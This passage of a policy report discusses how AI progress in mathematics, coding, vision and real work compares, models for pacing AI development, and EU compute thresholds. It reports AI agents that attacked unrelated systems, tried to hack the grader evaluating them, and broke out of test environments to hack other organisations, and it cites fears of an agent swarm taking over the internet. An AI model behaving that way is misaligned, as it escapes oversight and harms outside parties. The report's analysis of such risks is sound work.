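The likely reason for the acceleration is that computers can check answers in mathematics and coding automatically. Reinforcement learning requires a score for each of a model's attempts. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one or run tests on a piece of code, which makes millions of attempts affordable. The same training would cost far more if a person had to judge each attempt, and it would hardly work if each result took a year to appear, as it might for a new research direction.

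Automatic checking may be a common cause of progress in both text and images. A program can check the answer to a written math problem or a computer-drawn maze, but not the quality of an essay or the beauty of a photograph. If automatic checking is what matters, progress in mathematics is a better guide to progress on mazes than on essays, even though mazes are visual. This would also fit the rapid improvement in computer use, because a script can check whether a model saved the right file or changed the right spreadsheet cell.

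A program can also score WeirdML's problems, which complicates the explanation. Automatic checking may be necessary for this kind of progress but not sufficient. Developers also have to train models on similar tasks, and the skills have to still work when conditions change. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) similarly argues that software happens to meet four conditions that helped agents improve, and that other domains meet them to different degrees. On this view, growing software horizons measure ability on tasks with checkable specifications, not the ability to work dependably and independently in general.

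Work that needs judgment has lagged behind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on hard-to-score tasks. Some of the skill gained on checkable problems may carry over, or developers may be finding better ways to grade hard-to-score work. The most useful figure for a forecast is the rate of improvement on hard-to-score tasks, which could differ from the rate in mathematics because mathematical answers can be checked automatically.

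### Algorithmic progress in vision and language

Another way to compare fields is by how quickly researchers reduce the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated this for recognising images in ImageNet in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022). Anson Ho, Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues did the same for predicting text in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), using results from 2012 to 2023. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues that introduced the method behind the capabilities index estimated that the compute needed fell to about a sixth each year across a broad range of benchmarks.

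| What the estimate covers | Required compute halves every | Improvement per year | 95% interval for the yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (2022) | 9 months | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 times |
| Predicting text (2024) | 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 to 5.3 times |
| Broad benchmarks (2025) | 4.6 months | 6 times | – |

Image and text researchers use similar networks, training methods and chips, and an improvement found in one field often works in the other, as the transformer did. This could explain why the estimates for images and text are so close.

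But the match is weak evidence. The interval for images is wide enough to include rates half or twice as fast. Erdil and Besiroglu worked on both estimates, and similar statistical assumptions could have made the results more alike. Even identical rates could have separate causes.

An average over a decade also doesn't show when the improvements happened. If vision improved mostly early in the decade and language mostly late, the two could have the same average even though progress in one didn't help a forecaster predict progress in the other the following year. The transformer took about three years to become competitive in image recognition, and a delay that long can still leave the long-run averages equal.

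The sixfold figure measures broad ability on benchmarks, which can improve through reinforcement learning and other late stages of training, while the older language estimate measures only how well a model predicts text. The sixfold figure therefore doesn't show that progress in language has recently outpaced progress in vision. A fair comparison would apply the new method to visual benchmarks over the same years. Until someone does that, it is equally unwise to forecast AI as a whole from the old image recognition rate or vision alone from the new rate.

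### Speed is not the same as distance

A steady trend on a benchmark can mislead about when AI will be able to do useful work. Researchers prefer tests that are cheap to run and score, and developers can train for exactly those tests. METR also suspects that people create benchmarks in fields where they expect progress within months, so benchmarks would miss many of the fields where progress is slow. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, but the nine benchmarks METR examined tested hardly any of their main skills.

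The gap between benchmarks and work can be large even within software and research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours. Naam's estimates from the companies' own work were about 12 and 9 minutes, or 133 and 177 times shorter. Both ratios are larger than the gap METR had found between software and computer use.

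These ratios are a commentator's estimates, and the 26.7 hours is projected from the capabilities index rather than measured directly. Some requests inside a company are also vague or impossible. If a tenth of them were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, so the 80% horizon could be short even for a very capable model. Still, the correction for impossible requests would have to be enormous to remove the whole gap. Hong's test of real office work also suggests a gap, since the two models at the top of the capabilities index were among the six that fell short of an employee's standard.

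Time horizons can also give a distorted picture of progress on work that doesn't get much harder with length. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to evaluate AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, a rise from 60% to 70% is only about three-quarters of a doubling of the time horizon, which would make the doubling time 20 months. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by only 0.2, the same rise is 2.2 doublings of the horizon and the doubling time is about seven months.

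As Nguyen and Fithian point out, human time predicted success poorly in that study, so neither figure means much. The success rates are more useful. Mertens and colleagues found broad, gradual improvement instead of sudden jumps in a few occupations. They project success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, counting minimally sufficient work as success. This is the strongest evidence here for extending trends across domains, but it covers only tasks that a language model could attempt in text, so it doesn't support extending the trend to plumbing or surgery.

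Driving also has further to go because it must be more reliable. Someone who asks a model for a program can run it and ask again if it fails, so a 50% chance of success may be useful, but a passenger can't retry a failed drive. If the failure rate is constant, as in the Tesla calculation, a car with a 50% horizon of one hour has a 99% horizon of 52 seconds.

Suppose a self-driving car averages one hour between interventions and needs to average 10,000 hours before it can work without a driver, which requires 13.3 doublings. At four months per doubling this would take about four and a half years, and at 20 months it would take 22. A field can therefore improve exponentially for many years and still be unusable without supervision, while another with the same doubling time is close to working unsupervised because it started nearer the required reliability or needs less of it.

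Many jobs also can't be automated until AI masters the part that takes longest. If household robots can plan well enough by 2027 but can't handle soft objects well enough until 2035, mastering planning a year earlier won't produce a finished robot any sooner. METR makes the same point about AI research and the economy, whose automation dates depend on the last skills that AI masters. Rapid progress in mathematics can still help if AI researchers use the resulting models to improve robots, but the forecast must then include an estimate of how much those models speed up robotics research.

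The recent speed may be partly temporary. Developers once used very little compute for reinforcement learning and now use a great deal, but its share of their compute cannot keep multiplying. Horizons could then grow more slowly even if the method continued to work. Progress could also speed up if AI does more of the research, and extending a straight line through past data allows for neither possibility.

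### What a test of lead and lag would need

Mathematics was ahead of computer use in 2025, but this doesn't establish that changes in mathematics predict changes in computer use. To test that, researchers would need to measure both abilities repeatedly, on tests that remained difficult throughout the period. They would then check whether unusually fast progress in one tended to come before unusually fast progress in the other. Comparing the scores themselves would not be enough, because any two scores that rise over time will correlate.

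Any test of whether gains in one domain predict gains in another has to run in both directions. If gains in vision predict gains in mathematics six months later, and gains in mathematics predict gains in vision equally well, the simplest explanation is that both have a common cause and the dates are noisy. Some of this noise comes from using release dates, since a company may finish a model months before releasing it, and may release improvements in vision and mathematics together.

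The small amount of data is a serious obstacle. There were 15 quarters from the start of 2023 through the third quarter of 2026. With 15 independent pairs of quarterly changes, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and shifting one series by several quarters leaves fewer pairs. Testing nine different delays, from four quarters behind to four ahead, would give about a 37% chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent. Researchers should therefore choose the benchmarks and the delay before looking at the results.

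Researchers could adapt Epoch AI's method to test whether progress in one domain predicts progress in another. They could forecast progress in mathematics six months ahead from past results in mathematics, then add past results in vision and see whether the errors on later data shrink. They could then repeat the test with the two fields swapped. If the errors shrank in only one direction, across several periods of fast and slow progress, that would be good evidence that progress in one field helps predict later progress in the other.

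Even the closest studies do not measure the usual delay between progress in one domain and progress in another. METR compared levels and growth rates across domains, and Epoch AI looked for acceleration in each measure separately. Steinhardt's contest recorded vision and mathematics over the same year, but one leap in mathematics with no matching change in vision is not enough to estimate a typical delay. The accelerations that Epoch AI found began at around the same time, when reasoning models arrived. That timing fits a shared change in training better than one field leading the others, and a forecaster watching any one of the three measures would have had little advance notice of acceleration in the other two.

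## What uncertain timelines imply for the speed of development and deployment

Companies and governments have to choose how fast to proceed without knowing when powerful AI will arrive. The right choice depends on the date, what people would lose from a delay, how much harm it would prevent, and whether anyone could still slow down later.

### Two different speeds

Development means making models more capable, and deployment means putting finished models to use. A company can slow one without slowing the other. It could train a stronger model as fast as possible and keep it from customers for a year, or keep selling its current models and stop training better ones.

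Slower deployment protects people from harms that come from wide use, such as fraud, but does less to prevent harms that start with the developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the "grader" evaluating it. Keeping such agents from customers would not necessarily prevent an attack like this. Companies also use their newest models for their own research, so delaying a release need not slow development.

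Slower development has a different weakness, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explains by separating two kinds of danger. State hazard builds up each month that a model of a given capability is in use. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model, however long the advance takes. If a lab makes the same advances over twice as many months, the step hazard stays the same and the state hazard grows, unless safety research makes the models less dangerous in the meantime.

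A lab can also free up compute for safety research by serving customers less, without slowing development. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) starts from a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Taking compute from customers, mostly early on, lowers this chance to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the service they would otherwise have received while the lab developed its most advanced AI. If the chance at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases, the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

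That result depends on how a lab divides its compute. If capability research takes more than about 64% of it, slowing research becomes the way to improve safety that requires less sacrifice. Gan notes that, according to one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers.

### Why uncertainty favours neither speed

Becoming less certain about when powerful AI will arrive can strengthen or weaken the case for taking precautions now, depending on what one believed before. Suppose someone is sure that powerful AI is ten years away, then decides that it is equally likely to be two or eighteen years away. The average is still ten years, but the chance that it is two years away has risen from zero to 50%, which is a reason to take precautions sooner. Someone who had been sure that it was two years away and then came to the same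 view would have less reason to take precautions now, because that chance would have fallen from 100% to 50%.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe the resulting dilemma for governments. Governments that act too early may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules, while those that act too late may lose the chance to govern the technology at all. To choose between these risks, a government has to put some value on each.

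Suppose that delaying a powerful system by a year costs 20 units, whether or not powerful AI is near. If it is near, the delay cuts the chance of a 1,000-unit loss from 5% to 2%. The gain is then 3% of 1,000, or 30 units. If powerful AI is not near, the delay gains nothing. Waiting therefore pays only if

probability that AI is near × 30 > 20

which means a probability above two thirds. Other losses and risk reductions give very different thresholds:

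| Possible loss | Effect of waiting on the risk | Gain if AI is near | Waiting pays if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% to 2% | 30 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 5% to 1% | 40 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 5% to 4% | 10 | Never pays |
| 500 | 5% to 2% | 15 | Never pays |
| 2,000 | 5% to 2% | 60 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 5% to 2% | 300 | 7% |

Disagreements about dates change the decision only when the threshold for waiting lies between the two estimates. If "near" means a software explosion within three years and the threshold is 33%, Kokotajlo (above 50%) should wait and Erdil (10–20%) should go ahead, but at 7% both should wait. People who count human extinction as an enormous loss will have a low threshold, so they can support a delay even if they think powerful AI is probably decades away. Their case depends much more on whether the delay would reduce the risk than on when powerful AI will arrive.

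### When news from one modality would change the decision

Suppose a government thinks powerful AI is 60% likely to be near and faces the original threshold of two thirds. Its odds would have to rise from 1.5 to 2 to cross that threshold, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.33. A new vision model with a ratio of 1.1 would raise the probability only to 62%, so the government should not change its decision. A government starting at 30% would need a ratio of about 4.7. If the threshold were one third instead, it would need a ratio of only 1.17, and a modest surprise could be enough.

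Transfer alone gives news about vision a ratio close to 1, while an advance in automated AI research would deserve a larger one.

News about vision can also change the decision without changing anyone's timeline. If a model learns to operate any computer by looking at the screen, it can do more damage when something goes wrong. Suppose this raises the possible loss from 1,000 units to 1,200. The gain from waiting becomes 36 units and the threshold falls to 56%, so a government at 60% should now wait, even though it thinks powerful AI is as near as before. Vision tests can also inform decisions about household robots without any inference about general AI, because they measure part of what the robots have to do.

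A government that sees a 60% chance that powerful AI is near might also do better to decide later. Starting a year's delay now has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 − 20, or −2 units. If the government could first learn, without added danger, whether powerful AI is near, it would delay only if the answer was yes, and the expected value would be 0.6 × (30 − 20), or 6 units. Those 6 units are option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

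Option value is a reason here to postpone any delay in development, though people usually cite it as a reason to go slowly. The option has value only if the government will still be able to stop development when the new information arrives. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to build the capacity to govern AI now, whatever timelines they expect. In this example, that capacity would be worth up to 6 units.

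### Harm that cannot be undone

Option value favours going slowly when a mistake would be permanent. A government that delays a harmless technology can still release it a year later, but it may not be able to take back a harmful one after releasing it. The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

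Opponents of delay reply that waiting also does permanent harm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that advanced AI might cure. Defenders of caution can answer that extinction would be a larger loss, because it would also prevent every later cure and all future lives.

Delay is worth more if people learn something useful in the meantime. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. In his view, studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers. He now thinks researchers can learn enough from current models that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk.

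Gan's first paper shows how much this depends on the productivity of safety research. In its main scenario, a lab has to keep the risk of catastrophe below roughly 1% a month. Without new protection, the risk from its final model would be about 57 times that limit, so safety research must halve the risk nearly six times. If the lab used all its compute for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The lab has 30 months, which is the 18 it would need at full speed plus a year of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the lab could not meet the limit in time even by using all its compute for safety research.

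Safety research has large benefits when it is productive enough. In Gan's analysis, one plan that does this research first and then develops AI at the usual rate cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would get from AI services over five years. Gan took the 75% and the productivity figure from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured either. Amodei's optimism about an extra year or two also depends on how productive safety research is.

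### Rivals, spare computing power and lessons from use

A company that slows down may let a less careful one overtake it. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In the waiting example, suppose there is a one-in-four chance that such a rival uses the year to take the lead, and that the risk then rises to 7% instead of falling to 2%. If powerful AI is near, the average gain from waiting falls to 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 20, or 17.5 units. That is less than the loss from the delay itself, so waiting would never be worthwhile.

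Supporters of a slowdown answer that this is a reason to coordinate. Firms acting alone will probably go too fast, because they receive most of the profits and suffer only part of the damage. But others must be able to check that an agreement is being kept. Bostrom warns that some countries might cheat, and that development could move into secret or military programmes. A leader can more easily pause on its own and use part of its lead to work on safety, and that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

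Computing power also accumulates during a pause, a build-up that critics of pauses call a compute overhang. In Gan's scenario, a lab's compute doubles every six months, and four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. Suppose the lab does no capability research for a year and then goes back to using half its compute for it, as usual. By Gan's equations, the lab would then make 18 months' worth of progress in about 11 months. The year's pause would delay the final model by only about five months, and people would have less time to adjust to each advance.

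An overhang is a strong objection to a pause that ends without any limit on speed, but a weaker objection to pausing in general. After a year's pause, the same lab could follow its original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and spend much of the rest on safety. Making sure that it does so would be difficult, because a competitor might use all of its own chips to go faster. Algorithms may also improve during the pause, and they are harder to monitor than chips.

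Delay can also prolong a dangerous period. If the world faces a 1% risk of catastrophe every year until better AI makes it safer, getting through that period in 5 years instead of 10 cuts the total risk from about 10% to about 5%. Gan cites a 2026 paper by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner that shows how faster development can reduce total risk when stagnation is unsafe. The benefit disappears if doubling the speed also doubles the annual risk.

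Some lessons about a system come only from using it. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of going undetected in a test of 10,000 uses, but it should appear about ten times in a million. Joshua Gans, another economist, modelled this kind of learning in 2025 and found that it generally favours faster adoption.

Gradual release is a compromise between learning from use and avoiding widespread harm. A developer gives a system to a few users or one industry first, then expands access if nothing goes badly wrong. A million uses can reveal a rare fault before a billion people depend on the system. Gradual release works well when harm grows with the number of users and the developer can withdraw the product. It offers much less protection if a single copy could do catastrophic damage, or if the system behaves well until many copies can act together.

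*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives gradual release a mathematical basis. In its model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society. The firm learns both by scaling up and by waiting, but it cannot scale back down. It may know more than the regulator, and it cares too little about harm or gains too much from success. The regulator sets a maximum scale for each period and revises later limits as it learns more.

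Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adjustable speed limit gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn. The limit keeps a firm that ignores dangers from going faster, while still letting a firm that privately discovers a danger go slower. It works less well if the regulator can't tell how far the firm has scaled up, or if the first small step is already dangerous.

### Three models and their answers

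Three economic and philosophical models of AI risk lead to very different recommendations. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study deployment. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. The disaster would cause damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology could not switch back.

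Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. By Bayes' rule, 20 safe years lower the probability from 20% to about 8%. The best plan is to let each sector switch to the new technology once its yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back, starting with the sectors where damage would be smallest. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

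In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's power. Faster improvement also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of them. If the possible damage is smaller than the benefits, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that experimenting in a few sectors could make sense if early use taught useful lessons.

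In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for higher living standards, leaving out learning. In the first of two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Using AI is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10% divided by 1%). For an average American, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption.

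This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra goods less. How fast it rises depends on a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and if γ is 2, every doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
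| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If each year of use carries a 2% chance of extinction instead, the limit falls to five times a year's consumption. An average American is already above that limit, so in the model it is best not to use AI at all, whichever value of γ is right. Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures as illustrations, so the useful result is how sharply the best choice changes between them.

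In Jones's second model, people face the risk once, when they adopt AI. With γ at 2, growth of 10% a year justifies accepting a 4.9% chance of extinction, and even unlimited consumption would justify only 7.1%. But if AI also halves the yearly death rate, the acceptable risk at 10% growth rises to 29%, because added wealth brings diminishing benefits while a lower death rate directly offsets the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

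Bostrom, a philosopher, makes longer life the main benefit. People alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. When the only choice is between launching it now and never, launching gives a longer expected life as long as

(1 − chance of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any chance of extinction below about 97%.

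People can also wait for a safer system, and Bostrom calculates the best waiting time, t, in years:

t = (1/r) × ln(p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

Here p is the risk of extinction if the launch happens today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates without and with superintelligence are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400), and ln is the natural logarithm. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. Some of the results are:

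| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Waits are longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if safety improves very slowly, and the work is soon done if it improves very quickly. Under the formula, launching can also be optimal while the risk is still high. If the risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, people following the formula would wait more than nine years and then launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone, because another year of waiting would by then lead to more deaths on average than it prevented.

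Bostrom's later models assume that safety work goes fastest after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but just before they deploy it widely, because they can then study that system directly. The best plan is often to develop quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deployment, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Under some assumptions, it is best to speed up development to reach this productive period sooner.

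### The assumption behind the disagreement

Jones accepts a risk of 4.9% in one case and Bostrom accepts 97%. They weigh risks in nearly the same way, and most of the gap comes from how much longer they assume AI would let survivors live. Replacing the lifespans in Jones's formula with Bostrom's two, with γ at 2 and growth of 10%, raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to about 72%. Jones also gives less weight to benefits in the distant future, and weighting all years equally raises the result further to 97%, the same as Bostrom's.

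The same assumption explains much of why Bostrom's conclusions differ from Acemoglu and Lensman's. The household in their model never dies, so a delay only postpones some of its income. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting and miss the benefits entirely. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly extend life should therefore be much closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's view, even if they expect AI to make the world rich.

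Jones's model leaves out waiting for safer AI, though Jones agrees that waiting might be best. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, added pauses to the model. After correcting an error in August 2025, Houlden found that some pauses were worthwhile.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people already alive. If the billions who might live later also count, extinction destroys far more than the remaining years of today's population, and it can be worth waiting a long time for a small reduction in risk. Bostrom made this argument in 2003, and warned when posting the new paper online that it left out important considerations, including the aim of minimising the risk of extinction. Binder's 2021 essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes a rough estimate from this broader view, in which humanity might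 reasonably accept a risk of a few percent. People who cared only about their own survival would accept more.

However, concern for the future can also justify taking more risk. When Jones gives the future more weight and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation also lives longer. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. The many people who think extinction is worse should accept less risk than the formula suggests.

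### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Bostrom reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They consider superintelligence built with current knowledge almost certain to kill everyone. If they are right, the risk is above 97%, which is too high to justify launching it now even under Bostrom's simplest calculation. They disagree with Bostrom mainly about that probability and how fast safety work could lower it.

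Amodei wants AI development to slow down but not pause. In the September essay, Amodei warns that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei describes a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

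Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the AI race. Karpf agrees that racing for market share is dangerous but doubts that AI companies should police themselves, and points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei made the proposal. A slowdown could protect the leader's position, although it could also reduce its revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

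Koh and Sanguanmoo argue for gradual deployment. Their speed limit allows a technology to spread as evidence of its safety comes in, and it can also apply to development. Their position is closer to Amodei's than to Yudkowsky and Soares's, though their proof does not establish how low the limit should be for AI.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes the most detailed case for faster development, but with many qualifications. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he still recommends a pause before full deployment in many cases. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless calls the position accelerationist and finds it "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A defender in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper replies that the interests of people now alive can be one part of a broader moral view, and that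 what this part implies is worth working out.

Bostrom and Amodei both think extra time is most valuable when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. Amodei believes current models have reached that stage, so he thinks now is the time to slow down. Bostrom would save most of the delay until a system capable of superintelligence exists. Who is right depends partly on how much researchers can learn about later models from today's, and partly on whether companies could still stop once they had built one capable of superintelligence.

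## How pacing rules use capability measurements

A rule for pacing AI needs a trigger, a measurement that determines when a company or government should add safeguards, hold a model back or stop training. The main candidates are the computing power used in training, a general capability score, and tests in a particular field such as biology. Computing power and general scores are good triggers only if dangerous abilities rise roughly in step with other abilities. Field-specific tests don't depend on that, but someone has to choose the right fields.

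### Compute thresholds in the EU

The European Union's AI Act measures training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Its rules for large models apply to "general-purpose" ones, defined as models that show significant generality and competently perform a wide range of tasks. Because developers cannot easily check whether a model meets that definition, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) added an indicative criterion. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

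A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Stack reported that when the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used this much compute and another 126 that might have.

The list of modalities is the Commission's judgment about which abilities indicate generality. The Commission puts language first because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and adds that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". It includes image and video generators because they can produce many kinds of pictures, though it concedes that they usually have a narrower range of abilities. The training experiments support putting language first, but they give less reason to treat an image generator as general, since training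 on image generation did little even for visual understanding.

The criterion depends on a model's outputs, not its inputs. A network that takes photographs as input and outputs only boxes around objects does not meet it, and neither does a robot controller that outputs only movements, however much compute their developers used.

There are exceptions in both directions, as the Commission's own examples show:

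| Model | Training compute | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Probably |
| Only transcribes speech | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Only sharpens images | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Only plays chess or video games | 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |
| Generates text but does few tasks well | 10²² FLOP | No | No |

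A model below the threshold can also count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The EU AI Act's two compute thresholds place duties on developers but don't require them to slow down. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests,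 and the Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it used less compute.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

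OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first big test of these powers, because AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments in summer 2026 and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers to its questions and could open formal investigations that month or in January. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies at all, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

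Both sides can cite the guidelines. The Act's definition excludes models that companies use for research before putting them on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. But the Commission counts a model's life from the start of its main pretraining run, and requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks throughout. If the research exemption prevails, the law will offer the least protection when a model is new and its developer knows least about it.

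### How a compute threshold goes out of date

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold dates from 2023. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it in the following months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and EU governments. However, a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

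Developers also need less and less compute for the same ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He adds that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable in the world at release. These models could still be well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but on Kaplan's figures they would fall below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models.

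Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP in 2026, which is below even the EU's lower threshold. At the slower rate of 2.8 times a year, from the older study of text prediction, it would take about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

It isn't obvious whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold, because one number cannot serve two purposes. The Act treats a model as high-impact if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, so the threshold should rise as the best models improve. But a model that can help someone build a weapon is no safer because better models exist, and to catch such models the threshold should fall.

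Training compute also leaves out what a model gains from reasoning longer during use. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws around the size of pretraining runs just as companies were turning to reasoning. The EU's criterion tests for generality rather than danger, so a specialist model that designed only proteins would probably fall outside it, like the chess program, even if some of its designs were hazardous.

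A developer can estimate compute before training begins, which gives it a large advantage over every other trigger. But the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and says it may add benchmarks later. Kaplan describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to try out ideas. Limiting a company's total compute might therefore slow progress even where limiting each training run would not.

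### A limit on how well models predict text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a trigger somewhere between compute and capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that companies should compare their models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower loss means better prediction. Companies would agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a stated standard. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, which is equivalent to choosing between roughly two equally likely tokens.

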